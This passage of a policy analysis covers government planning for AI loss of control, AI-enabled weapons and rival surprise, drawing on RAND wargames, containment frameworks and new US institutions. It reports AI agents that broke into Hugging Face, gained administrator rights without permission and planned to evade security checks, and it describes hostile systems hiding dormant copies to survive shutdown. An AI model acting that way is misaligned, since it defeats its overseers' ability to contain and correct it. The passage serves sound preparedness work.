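| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated DNA sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers build watermarks and tracing into biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Governments expand screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

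The triggers concern the step from information to physical work, so a chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question would not set one off. But several of the actions cannot wait for their triggers, because without them the triggers could be missed. A supplier without tracing tools may not know that AI designed a sequence, and without independent tests or new laboratory trials, people may not discover that AI has reduced the need for experience. In 2023 the trigger could work because the hospital records already existed, but for AI, governments would first have to pay for much of the monitoring.

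A trigger also fails if people dispute whether it has occurred, as METR and Anthropic did over automated research. A trigger that uses the word "substantially" is open to the same kind of dispute. A better version would specify a test, a score and the person who must act on the result.

Governments need to check triggers more often in AI planning than in water planning. If a capability doubles every four months, it will double three times between annual reviews. A government that needs two years to put a countermeasure in place must set its trigger well below the level of capability it fears. That will produce more false alarms, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse.

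### What early warning is worth

The example also gives a price for information. With a 40% chance of fast progress, the best plan is the split, with an expected loss of 40. A government that knew the future in advance would choose control if progress was going to be fast and biodefence if it was going to be slow. Its expected loss would be

0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28

Perfect warning is therefore worth 12, and real warning is worth less because it can be wrong. For the next table, we assume the warning is equally likely to be right whether progress is fast or slow.

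| Reliability of the sign | Expected loss | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 35.6 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 39.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 40.0 | 0 |

An indicator that is right 60% of the time has no value here, because the government would split the budget whatever it showed. This is a reason to prefer a few good measures of AI progress to many weak ones.

Warning must also come while the government can still change its plan. If the money is already spent, even a perfect warning is worth nothing. If a perfect warning has a 50% chance of arriving in time, its value falls to 6. The costs of changing course, such as cancelling contracts and retraining staff, must also be subtracted. A government can make the same warning more useful by signing shorter contracts or training staff to do both jobs.

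The figure of 12 is only part of the case for guarding against surprise, because it measures the benefit of choosing between two programmes when planners already know which two futures are possible. Suppose that fast progress also gave a rival a new weapon that added 50 to the loss under every plan. Perfect warning of the pace would still be worth 12, since none of the plans would stop the weapon. A defence that cancelled the extra harm would be worth 0.4 × 50 = 20, whether or not anyone foresaw the weapon.

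Planners may also have left the scenario that actually occurs off their list. They cannot calculate the value of warning about something they have not imagined, but they can shorten the time they need to respond and keep some money and people uncommitted.

### Planning for the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that governments should prepare for an AI crisis whether or not they expect rapid progress. They base this on how often events have overturned presidents' plans. Before the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush wanted to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope for a stable relationship with Moscow. In each case, Chorev and Predd write, officials could see many of the underlying forces but had mostly failed to plan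 for the hardest outcomes. They think AI could force similar changes this decade.

This advice is convincing for preparation, which is usually cheap enough to be worthwhile even if a crisis is unlikely, but much less so for allocating a whole budget. A government that treated fast progress as certain would spend everything on control, and in the example it would lose 30 more than necessary if progress turned out to be slow.

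Worst-case thinking is also unreliable when an enormous loss has a tiny probability. Suppose that in a third future AI systems take over permanently, causing a loss of 10,000, which the control plan would reduce to 9,000. Fast and slow progress divide the remaining probability 40 to 60, as before. Control has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a takeover is 1%, but the split does if the chance is 0.1%. The choice changes at about 0.6%, and no evidence can reliably distinguish 0.1% from 1% for an event that has never happened.

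Minimising regret makes this worse, because it selects control however small the chance of a takeover. Anderson and Zachary show that rules based on the largest loss behave like extreme risk aversion, with the worst scenario outweighing all others as long as its probability is above zero. Anyone who could invent a worse scenario could then redirect the budget.

One safeguard is to ask what a programme would change as well as how bad the outcome would be. Even if planners assign a takeover a loss of 10,000, they have no reason to fund a programme that would not make it less likely or less severe. They can also require a plausible causal chain with checkable steps before they add a scenario to the list.

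These safeguards do not rule out concern about loss of control, because many who hold it, including Christiano, do not think the probability is tiny. A 10% chance of catastrophe would deserve attention under any of the four methods, so a sceptic has to dispute their evidence.

Even planners who leave out extinction would still have large losses to prevent. An article in Breakthrough Journal points out that a nuclear war started with AI's help could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

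### Which threat should come first?

The case for putting **misuse** first is that it needs the least new capability. It is therefore dangerous under both fast and slow progress.

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that he preferred to work first on concrete dangers, such as cyber and biological attack, because people disagree less about them. He took existential questions seriously but found them "too imponderable at the moment". The host, Nathan Labenz, replied that this order seemed to assume longer timelines. Sullivan answered that concrete work would build policy tools and habits of cooperation that would also help in an extreme scenario, even one that arrived in 2027.

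Sullivan is probably right about some of these tools. A government that can test a model for dangerous biological capabilities already has access to the developer and has staff who understand the results. But experience with DNA screening doesn't help anyone learn how to stop an AI agent that hides its work. The July break-in has also made loss of control much easier to assess than it was when he spoke.

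Loss of control could come first because it may be irreversible. A government that neglects biodefence can still correct the mistake after a devastating attack, but nobody could correct anything after a permanent takeover. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* comes close to this view. It recommends that no one develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the global risk tolerable.

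The report recommends that remedy for only some futures. The workshop, held in Ottawa in March 2025 with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives, considered five. If AI stalls, the report recommends promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences. If progress stops short of AGI, it recommends managing disruption and coordinating regulation. In the three futures with superintelligence, it calls for international cooperation to prevent war, keep a single superintelligence serving humanity, or stop the development of uncontrollable systems, depending on the scenario. The argument from irreversibility is strongest in the last of these. It gives less reason to put preventing loss of control ahead of biodefence when the likely loss of control is limited and governments could reverse it.

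Those who put **rivals** first argue that a state that falls behind loses other options. Without frontier AI, it may be unable to insist on safety rules, check what others are building or defend itself against what they build. How far this holds depends on the kind of competition. Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who built AI systems for the US government, describe eight futures in a Foreign Affairs essay reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each future combines answers to three questions: whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

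The case for a race is strongest if all three answers are yes. An official who was 70% sure of each would give that future about a 34% chance (0.7³ = 0.343) if the answers were independent. The chance could be higher because China is more likely to race if it thinks superintelligence is near. Even in that future, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to work with China on preventing loss of control. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, they think defences matter more than containment. If AI never reaches superintelligence, they would worry less about loss of control and more about misuse.

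CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) makes a stronger objection to putting rivals first. Military superiority helps deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. Pursuing it also introduces more complex systems, which rivals then copy, often with weaker safety standards. CNAS therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control. The objection applies more to building new weapons than to learning what rivals are doing, so a state could accept it and still spend more on intelligence.

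Analysts also disagree about what winning the AI race would mean. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the United States is preparing for a short race to AGI when it should prepare for a long competition between countries to put AI to use. On that view, even a government concerned above all with rivals would have little reason to cut safety testing to reach AGI a few months earlier.

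The fourth candidate is **ordinary resilience**. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson expects AI to make such failures routine, so what matters for a country is the benefit it keeps after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

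A hypothetical case shows how a country that starts later could gain more overall. One country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 50 to accidents. Another starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses 20. The first keeps 50 a year and the second 70, so their totals are equal seven years after the first country starts, and the second leads from then on. This assumes that the first country does not use its two-year lead to stop the second. People who give priority to the threat from rivals fear that a leading country would do this.

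Jackson's argument applies to a wide range of futures between abundance and catastrophe, and planners can build resilience without predicting which threat will arrive. But resilience does little against an AI system that has permanently displaced human decision-makers.

The best-supported ranking seems to put resilience first, then measures against misuse that work with today's technology. Research on control should receive steady funding at the same time, because it takes years and cannot be rushed after a warning. Strong evidence that AI agents could survive for weeks against skilled opposition would justify moving control to the top. If a rival were turning new AI into weapons much faster than expected, the case for putting rivals first would be stronger.

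### When remedies conflict

In an interview with RAND, Mitre describes how a remedy for one problem can worsen another. A crash programme to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project, makes sense if the main goal is for the United States to lead, but it might push China to race, which would make the world less stable. A moratorium until people are certain they can control AI addresses the danger of a rogue system, but lets China or another country move ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. Mitre's advice is to consider all the problems and "not over-optimize for any one".

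The conflict is more severe in some futures than in others. A moratorium that China joined and each side could verify would give neither a lead. Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile if breakthroughs are hard to copy, because the side that broke it could gain a lasting advantage. They think a deal is more likely if copying is easy, since both countries would then fear dangerous AI spreading to terrorists and rogue states.

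Smaller measures can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Mitre wants cyber operators to experiment with the newest models, which would help prevent surprise but also give unproven systems access to sensitive work. Secrecy protects models from theft but also hides problems from outside inspectors. Sullivan and Feldman suggest openly releasing safe versions of American models if China is competing mainly to spread its own systems, but anyone could then try to remove the safeguards.

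Domestic politics adds further conflicts. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Sebastian Mallaby says American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims partly work against one another. An official who promises all three has not yet said which one they would compromise on.

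### Measures that help against several threats

Some measures avoid much of this conflict because they are useful against more than one threat. The table gives the main candidates.

| Measure | Loss of control | AI-enabled WMD | Strategic surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere | Keeps models from criminals | Stops a rival catching up by theft |
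| Government experts testing unreleased models | Finds dangerous behaviour | Finds dangerous knowledge | Shows what domestic companies can do |
| Backups and manual operation for infrastructure | Makes it easier to shut systems down | Keeps hospitals and supplies running after an attack | Limits a rival's cyber strike |
| Screening DNA orders | Obstructs a system that seeks a pathogen | Obstructs human attackers | Little effect |
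| Incident reports and crisis channels between rivals | Gives others time to contain a system | Speeds up the response to an outbreak | Makes an accident less likely to look like an attack |

Several of these measures appear in studies that began from different problems. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more government expertise in AI and stronger infrastructure to prepare for cyber attacks. To deal with accidents, CNAS recommended agreed reporting systems and common contingency plans with opponents. To prevent misuse, the Ottawa workshop proposed limiting access to tools for making biological material. This overlap is modest evidence that the measures do not depend on one theory of AI risk, though many of the people involved read one another's work.

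*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and ends with "no-regret" steps that could begin any of them. Taken literally, the term is too strong, because money spent on one step is unavailable for another. A fairer test is whether a step is worth its cost in every future on the list. If backup systems cost 3 and reduced every loss in the example by 5, they would pass this test however likely fast progress was.

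Contingency plans also pass this test easily. Mitre told senators to prepare plans both for loss of control and for a Chinese technological surprise. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of their eight futures, with intelligence agencies watching for signs of which one is approaching. Under their proposal, officials would choose a most likely future as a base case, then check which policies would still work if that choice proved wrong, which they could reverse and which would do damage. This is a fairly sensible way to combine the four methods, since officials would use probabilities to guide the main budget, adopt robust measures to protect against error and reconsider when a trigger is met.

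Officials who funded shared measures, such as backups, would still have to decide how to divide the rest of the money between control and biodefence. If backups reduced every loss by 5, the thresholds would stay at 22% and 57%.

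## What governments have rehearsed and put in place

Much of the evidence on how officials might handle an AI emergency comes from RAND's Day After AGI exercises. In each one, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on national security. They have two hours and no preparation. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and changes halfway through, usually for the worse. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the organisation has run hundreds of them.

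RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to address most of them in advance. Girven, who works on the exercises, says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

### A cyberattack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a loss-of-control scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible.

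A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

| Run | Current or former US officials | RAND and other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

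Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and most of those took part in the last run. RAND invited officials from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. RAND does not list the Department of Homeland Security among them, although the players used that department's list of critical sectors to decide what to protect.

The players' main difficulty was that they did not know whom they were fighting. The responses they favoured for each suspect were incompatible.

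| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks across borders | Necessary partner |

Suppose officials thought there was a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that a rogue AI agent was and a 20% chance that terrorists were. China would be the most likely suspect, but a response against it would have a 50% chance of being wrong. A mistake would also alienate a country whose help the United States needed.

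That is a reason to wait for better evidence, but the players also feared further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. They looked for steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and run them, some of which were foreign. A shutdown command sent over a compromised network might not work, so some players wanted off switches built into the machines. Two groups discussed how putting such switches in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

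Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack, but they had no reliable way to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications it would need to coordinate a response. All four wanted to cooperate with China and thought a private channel for this should exist before a crisis.

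Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, and that most of the useful work therefore had to be done before the attack.

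### A claim to have reached AGI

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise about rivalry. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it says represents AGI, and asks the government for support.

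The players had to judge the technical claims that China could meet its timetable and that the company had built AGI. The company had an obvious interest in being believed. Players wanted the government to be able to assess advanced AI at home and abroad, and to agree in advance how it would work with AI companies.

The players' recommendations depended largely on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Players who feared falling behind China more than AI itself wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

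Players often suggested helping American companies by investing more money and relaxing energy rules. They also considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. That might speed up development, but it would make the companies more valuable targets for rivals' spies, who already try to steal model weights.

An official who shared Fearon's doubts about decisive advantages would have little reason to bypass normal procedures, even if the company's claim were true. Officials could settle much of the argument over such advantages before a crisis, because it depends more on what AGI could do to a nuclear-armed rival than on whether one company has built it.

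### What an exercise can show

An exercise can show officials, before any real attack, that they lack a tool or a piece of information. The Robot Insurgency players, for example, found that they had no detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk.

An exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is, because its designers decide what happens. RAND assumed that AI agents could spread around the world within a week. It also told the players definitively who was responsible, which real officials might never learn. The players knew the exercise was about AGI, which gave them a reason to suspect AI that real officials would lack.

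Agreement between four groups is also fairly weak evidence. Even if only 70% of such groups would raise a particular concern, all four would raise it 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Two-thirds of the players were analysts, so the results partly reflect the beliefs of people who already study these problems. Several of the philanthropic funders support work on AI risk, though RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

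RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the missing tools available, such as a way to trace the attack quickly. This would be more informative than repeating the original, because comparing groups with and without fast attribution would give governments some evidence of how much it improves decisions. If groups with it hesitated just as long, something else would be causing the delay, perhaps the lack of any good way to shut machines down.

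### The steps of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a loss of control into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery. These resemble the standard steps for a cyber incident. Gruetzemacher focuses on containment and the steps after it, and notes that a 2025 RAND framework by Somani and colleagues focuses on preparing organisations and coordinating the many parties involved.

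Gruetzemacher defines loss of control narrowly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify. For more serious cases, he proposes cutting AI systems off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity they need to operate. How this should be done depends on whether the system is working against its operators.

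| Severity | If the system is hostile | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Monitor it closely, isolate it and use other AI against it | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| Middle | Shut down networks and deny it computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks |
| Highest | Shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

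The measures for accidents are circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. A hostile system would adapt to such measures, so Gruetzemacher wants officials to authorise each step against it and be ready to escalate.

The distinction makes sense, but officials may not be able to tell which case they face. RAND's players had this difficulty and wanted a way to find out whether an attack was accidental. The July agents fit both descriptions. Gruetzemacher counts spontaneous coordination among many agents as accidental, but these agents also planned how to evade security checks. A circuit-breaker that reset quickly might have let them start again.

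Even after successful containment, a hostile system might have dormant copies of itself hidden on ordinary devices, which could restart when the networks came back. Officials would have to remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, while every extra day of shutdown did more damage. Confirming that the last copy is gone may be the hardest step to plan for, because nobody has a proven way to do it.

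Preparation affects which measures a government would be willing to use. Under the cost-loss rule, a response is worthwhile when the probability of disaster exceeds *C*/*L*, the cost of the response divided by the loss it would prevent. Halting one data centre at a cost of 1 to prevent a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, assuming it works. Cutting off the national power supply to prevent the same loss, at a cost of 400, would be worthwhile only above 40%. Backup systems that reduced that cost to 100 would lower the threshold to 10%.

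Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. He gives priority to food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity. These preparations would also help in a storm or a war. But leaders who find shutdowns easy to order may order more of them by mistake.

He also suggests that resilience could make some otherwise hopeless cases manageable, though expensive. For example, robots and other autonomous machines could have hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Even a very intelligent system could not get around these limits by argument or calculation. The idea is attractive because it does not depend on solving misalignment, but replacing a whole country's control systems would take years.

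### Who could act

Much of the authority to respond belongs to companies rather than governments.

| Step | Who is best placed to act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers and the owners of affected networks | A general federal duty to inform the government |
| Verification and attribution | Intelligence and law enforcement agencies, with AI companies' help | A quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI agent |
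| Containment | Owners of data centres, networks and machines | A tested way for officials to coordinate a large shutdown |
| Neutralising the threat | No obvious institution | A way to find hidden copies and confirm that they are gone |
| Recovery | Owners of infrastructure and emergency agencies | Backups that would survive, and a detailed plan |

The President could presumably order drastic steps in an emergency, but an order is of little use if nobody knows which machines to switch off. Players in Smith and colleagues' game thought the government had neither a plan for this nor the means to carry one out. Developers also decide for themselves when to stop training their models, as OpenAI did after its incidents in 2026. That can work when a company recognises the danger, but OpenAI had failed to do so in June.

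Containment could also require action in several countries. Gruetzemacher expects that governments would have to cooperate or be willing to violate one another's sovereignty, for example by disabling a foreign data centre. Some governments have begun to examine their own position. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the Ottawa workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios*. Britain has its AI Security Institute, but Gruetzemacher cites a 2026 study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone that finds gaps in how the government would handle a loss of control.

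### The Pentagon's committee

Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee in December 2025, in the defence act for 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the Pentagon to prepare a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI. The committee must forecast where the technology is heading, assess how America's adversaries may use it, and develop ways to defend against them. It must also study how commanders could override the armed forces' AI systems.

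Its members are senior enough to change policy. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the main armed services sit on it. But all the members come from the defence establishment, and dealing with an AI-designed virus or a shutdown of the civilian power grid would mostly be other departments' responsibility.

The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. In *The NDAA*, a July commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn that busy members may hand the work to subordinates who will write an acceptable report and postpone the hard disagreements. The law requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee might meet just three or four times before the report is due. It was supposed to exist by 1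 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it by 30 June. The Pentagon had no duty to announce it, so this does not show that the deadline was missed.

Some members of Congress are following the committee's work, and in March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to brief his staff on it within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think pressure from Congress will matter most after the report, because the committee will then continue for 11 months, until the end of 2027, with no further deadlines. It could do very little in that time if Congress loses interest.

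The Pentagon's priorities are another obstacle. In a January memo on AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A committee that found serious problems with control might therefore have to argue against its department's strategy.

The same defence act sets up a separate team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. But the Pentagon does not have to finish assessing its major systems until January 2028, about two years after the law passed. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. The definition of a major system also excludes systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people.

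### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October 2026, has a broader membership than the Pentagon's committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and his vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research programmes. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

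The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 12 February 2027 if counted from 15 October, when it adopted its charter. Hindustan Times reports that its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The study it commissioned from the President's science advisers covers the three areas Gold lists: cyber and infrastructure, biosecurity, and model control.

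Citing a White House account, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Democrats in Congress doubt that it will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but both agencies have legal powers that a temporary task force does not.

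The Force's most practical project so far is an incident-reporting system. Stan reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, will build it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require companies to report incidents. Clayton seems to favour strict responsibility. He said that if an AI product hacks a website, the company that made it is responsible (MeriTalk).

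The warning such a system provides will depend on what companies have to report. If the rule covered only serious breaches, OpenAI's staff would have had to decide whether the June alert was serious enough to report, and the government might have heard nothing until the attack on Hugging Face. Requiring companies to report specific events, such as an agent gaining administrator rights without permission, would have given the government more than a week's notice. It would also produce many reports of harmless faults, which officials would need the time and skill to sort through.

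### The voluntary accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary. The vice president presented it as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

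At first the accord had few public details, but on 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed some dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will "aim to" have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

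The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they address the kind of failure behind the incidents of 2026. Outside auditors could help when a company's own staff misjudge the warning signs. But a company that hires its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. The accord would be more convincing if auditors could report directly to the government or publish their findings without the company's approval.

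The dates at least make it possible to check whether the companies keep their promises. But a company could meet every date with weak standards, so the content of the standards will be more informative than their existence.

### What Congress has done

Congress could write some of these arrangements into law through the 2027 defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, as Cooper and Burke note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues found that the drafts dealt with autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. The provisions on autonomous weapons bear directly on human control of military AI, and those on adversaries' capabilities bear directly on strategic surprise.

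The bill then became tied up in a dispute over defence spending and possible new military action against Iran. In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and the spending together (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats were set to control both chambers in the next Congress and had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. The Steering Committee's report is due in the first weeks of that Congress, so Democrats may scrutinise it more closely than its Republican sponsors would have.

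### How well each threat is covered

**Loss of control** has received the most attention since the summer. The accord, the planned reporting system and part of the science advisers' study all deal with it. They mostly help with prevention and detection, whereas RAND's players struggled most with attribution and containment. Governments could start addressing those weaknesses at little cost by rehearsing a shutdown with a few data-centre and power companies, without having to agree on how likely a takeover is.

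Existing institutions are better suited to handling AI-enabled weapons, since health and law enforcement agencies already deal with outbreaks and terrorism. A summary of the government's 2025 AI plan lists biosecurity among the plan's priorities (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025)). In November the Justice Department announced a task force against criminal and foreign misuse of AI. The task force will also be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force includes the FBI and will recommend which cases to pursue first. Prosecution can deter fraudsters and smugglers but will do little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack.

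Prosecution would also do little about accidents. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. In that scenario, laboratory safety and disease surveillance would matter more than finding people with bad intentions. The accord's published milestones do not mention weapons or bind the suppliers of DNA and laboratory equipment, who control some of the best-supported checks.

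**Strategic surprise** is mainly the Pentagon committee's job. The committee must look at adversaries' pursuit of AGI, which the science advisers' study leaves out. But American companies hold much of the best evidence about what AI can do, and under the accord and the reporting system, that evidence will go to the Force, not the committee. Clayton is unusually well placed to connect the two, because he oversees the intelligence agencies and chairs the body that deals with the companies.

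There was already one small test of this at the December meeting, where officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Encouragingly, the government assessed a possible surprise and discussed it with the companies. But the assessment does not rule out a threat that is slower or affects only a few systems, and agencies that need eight years to change their encryption would have to prepare for that too.
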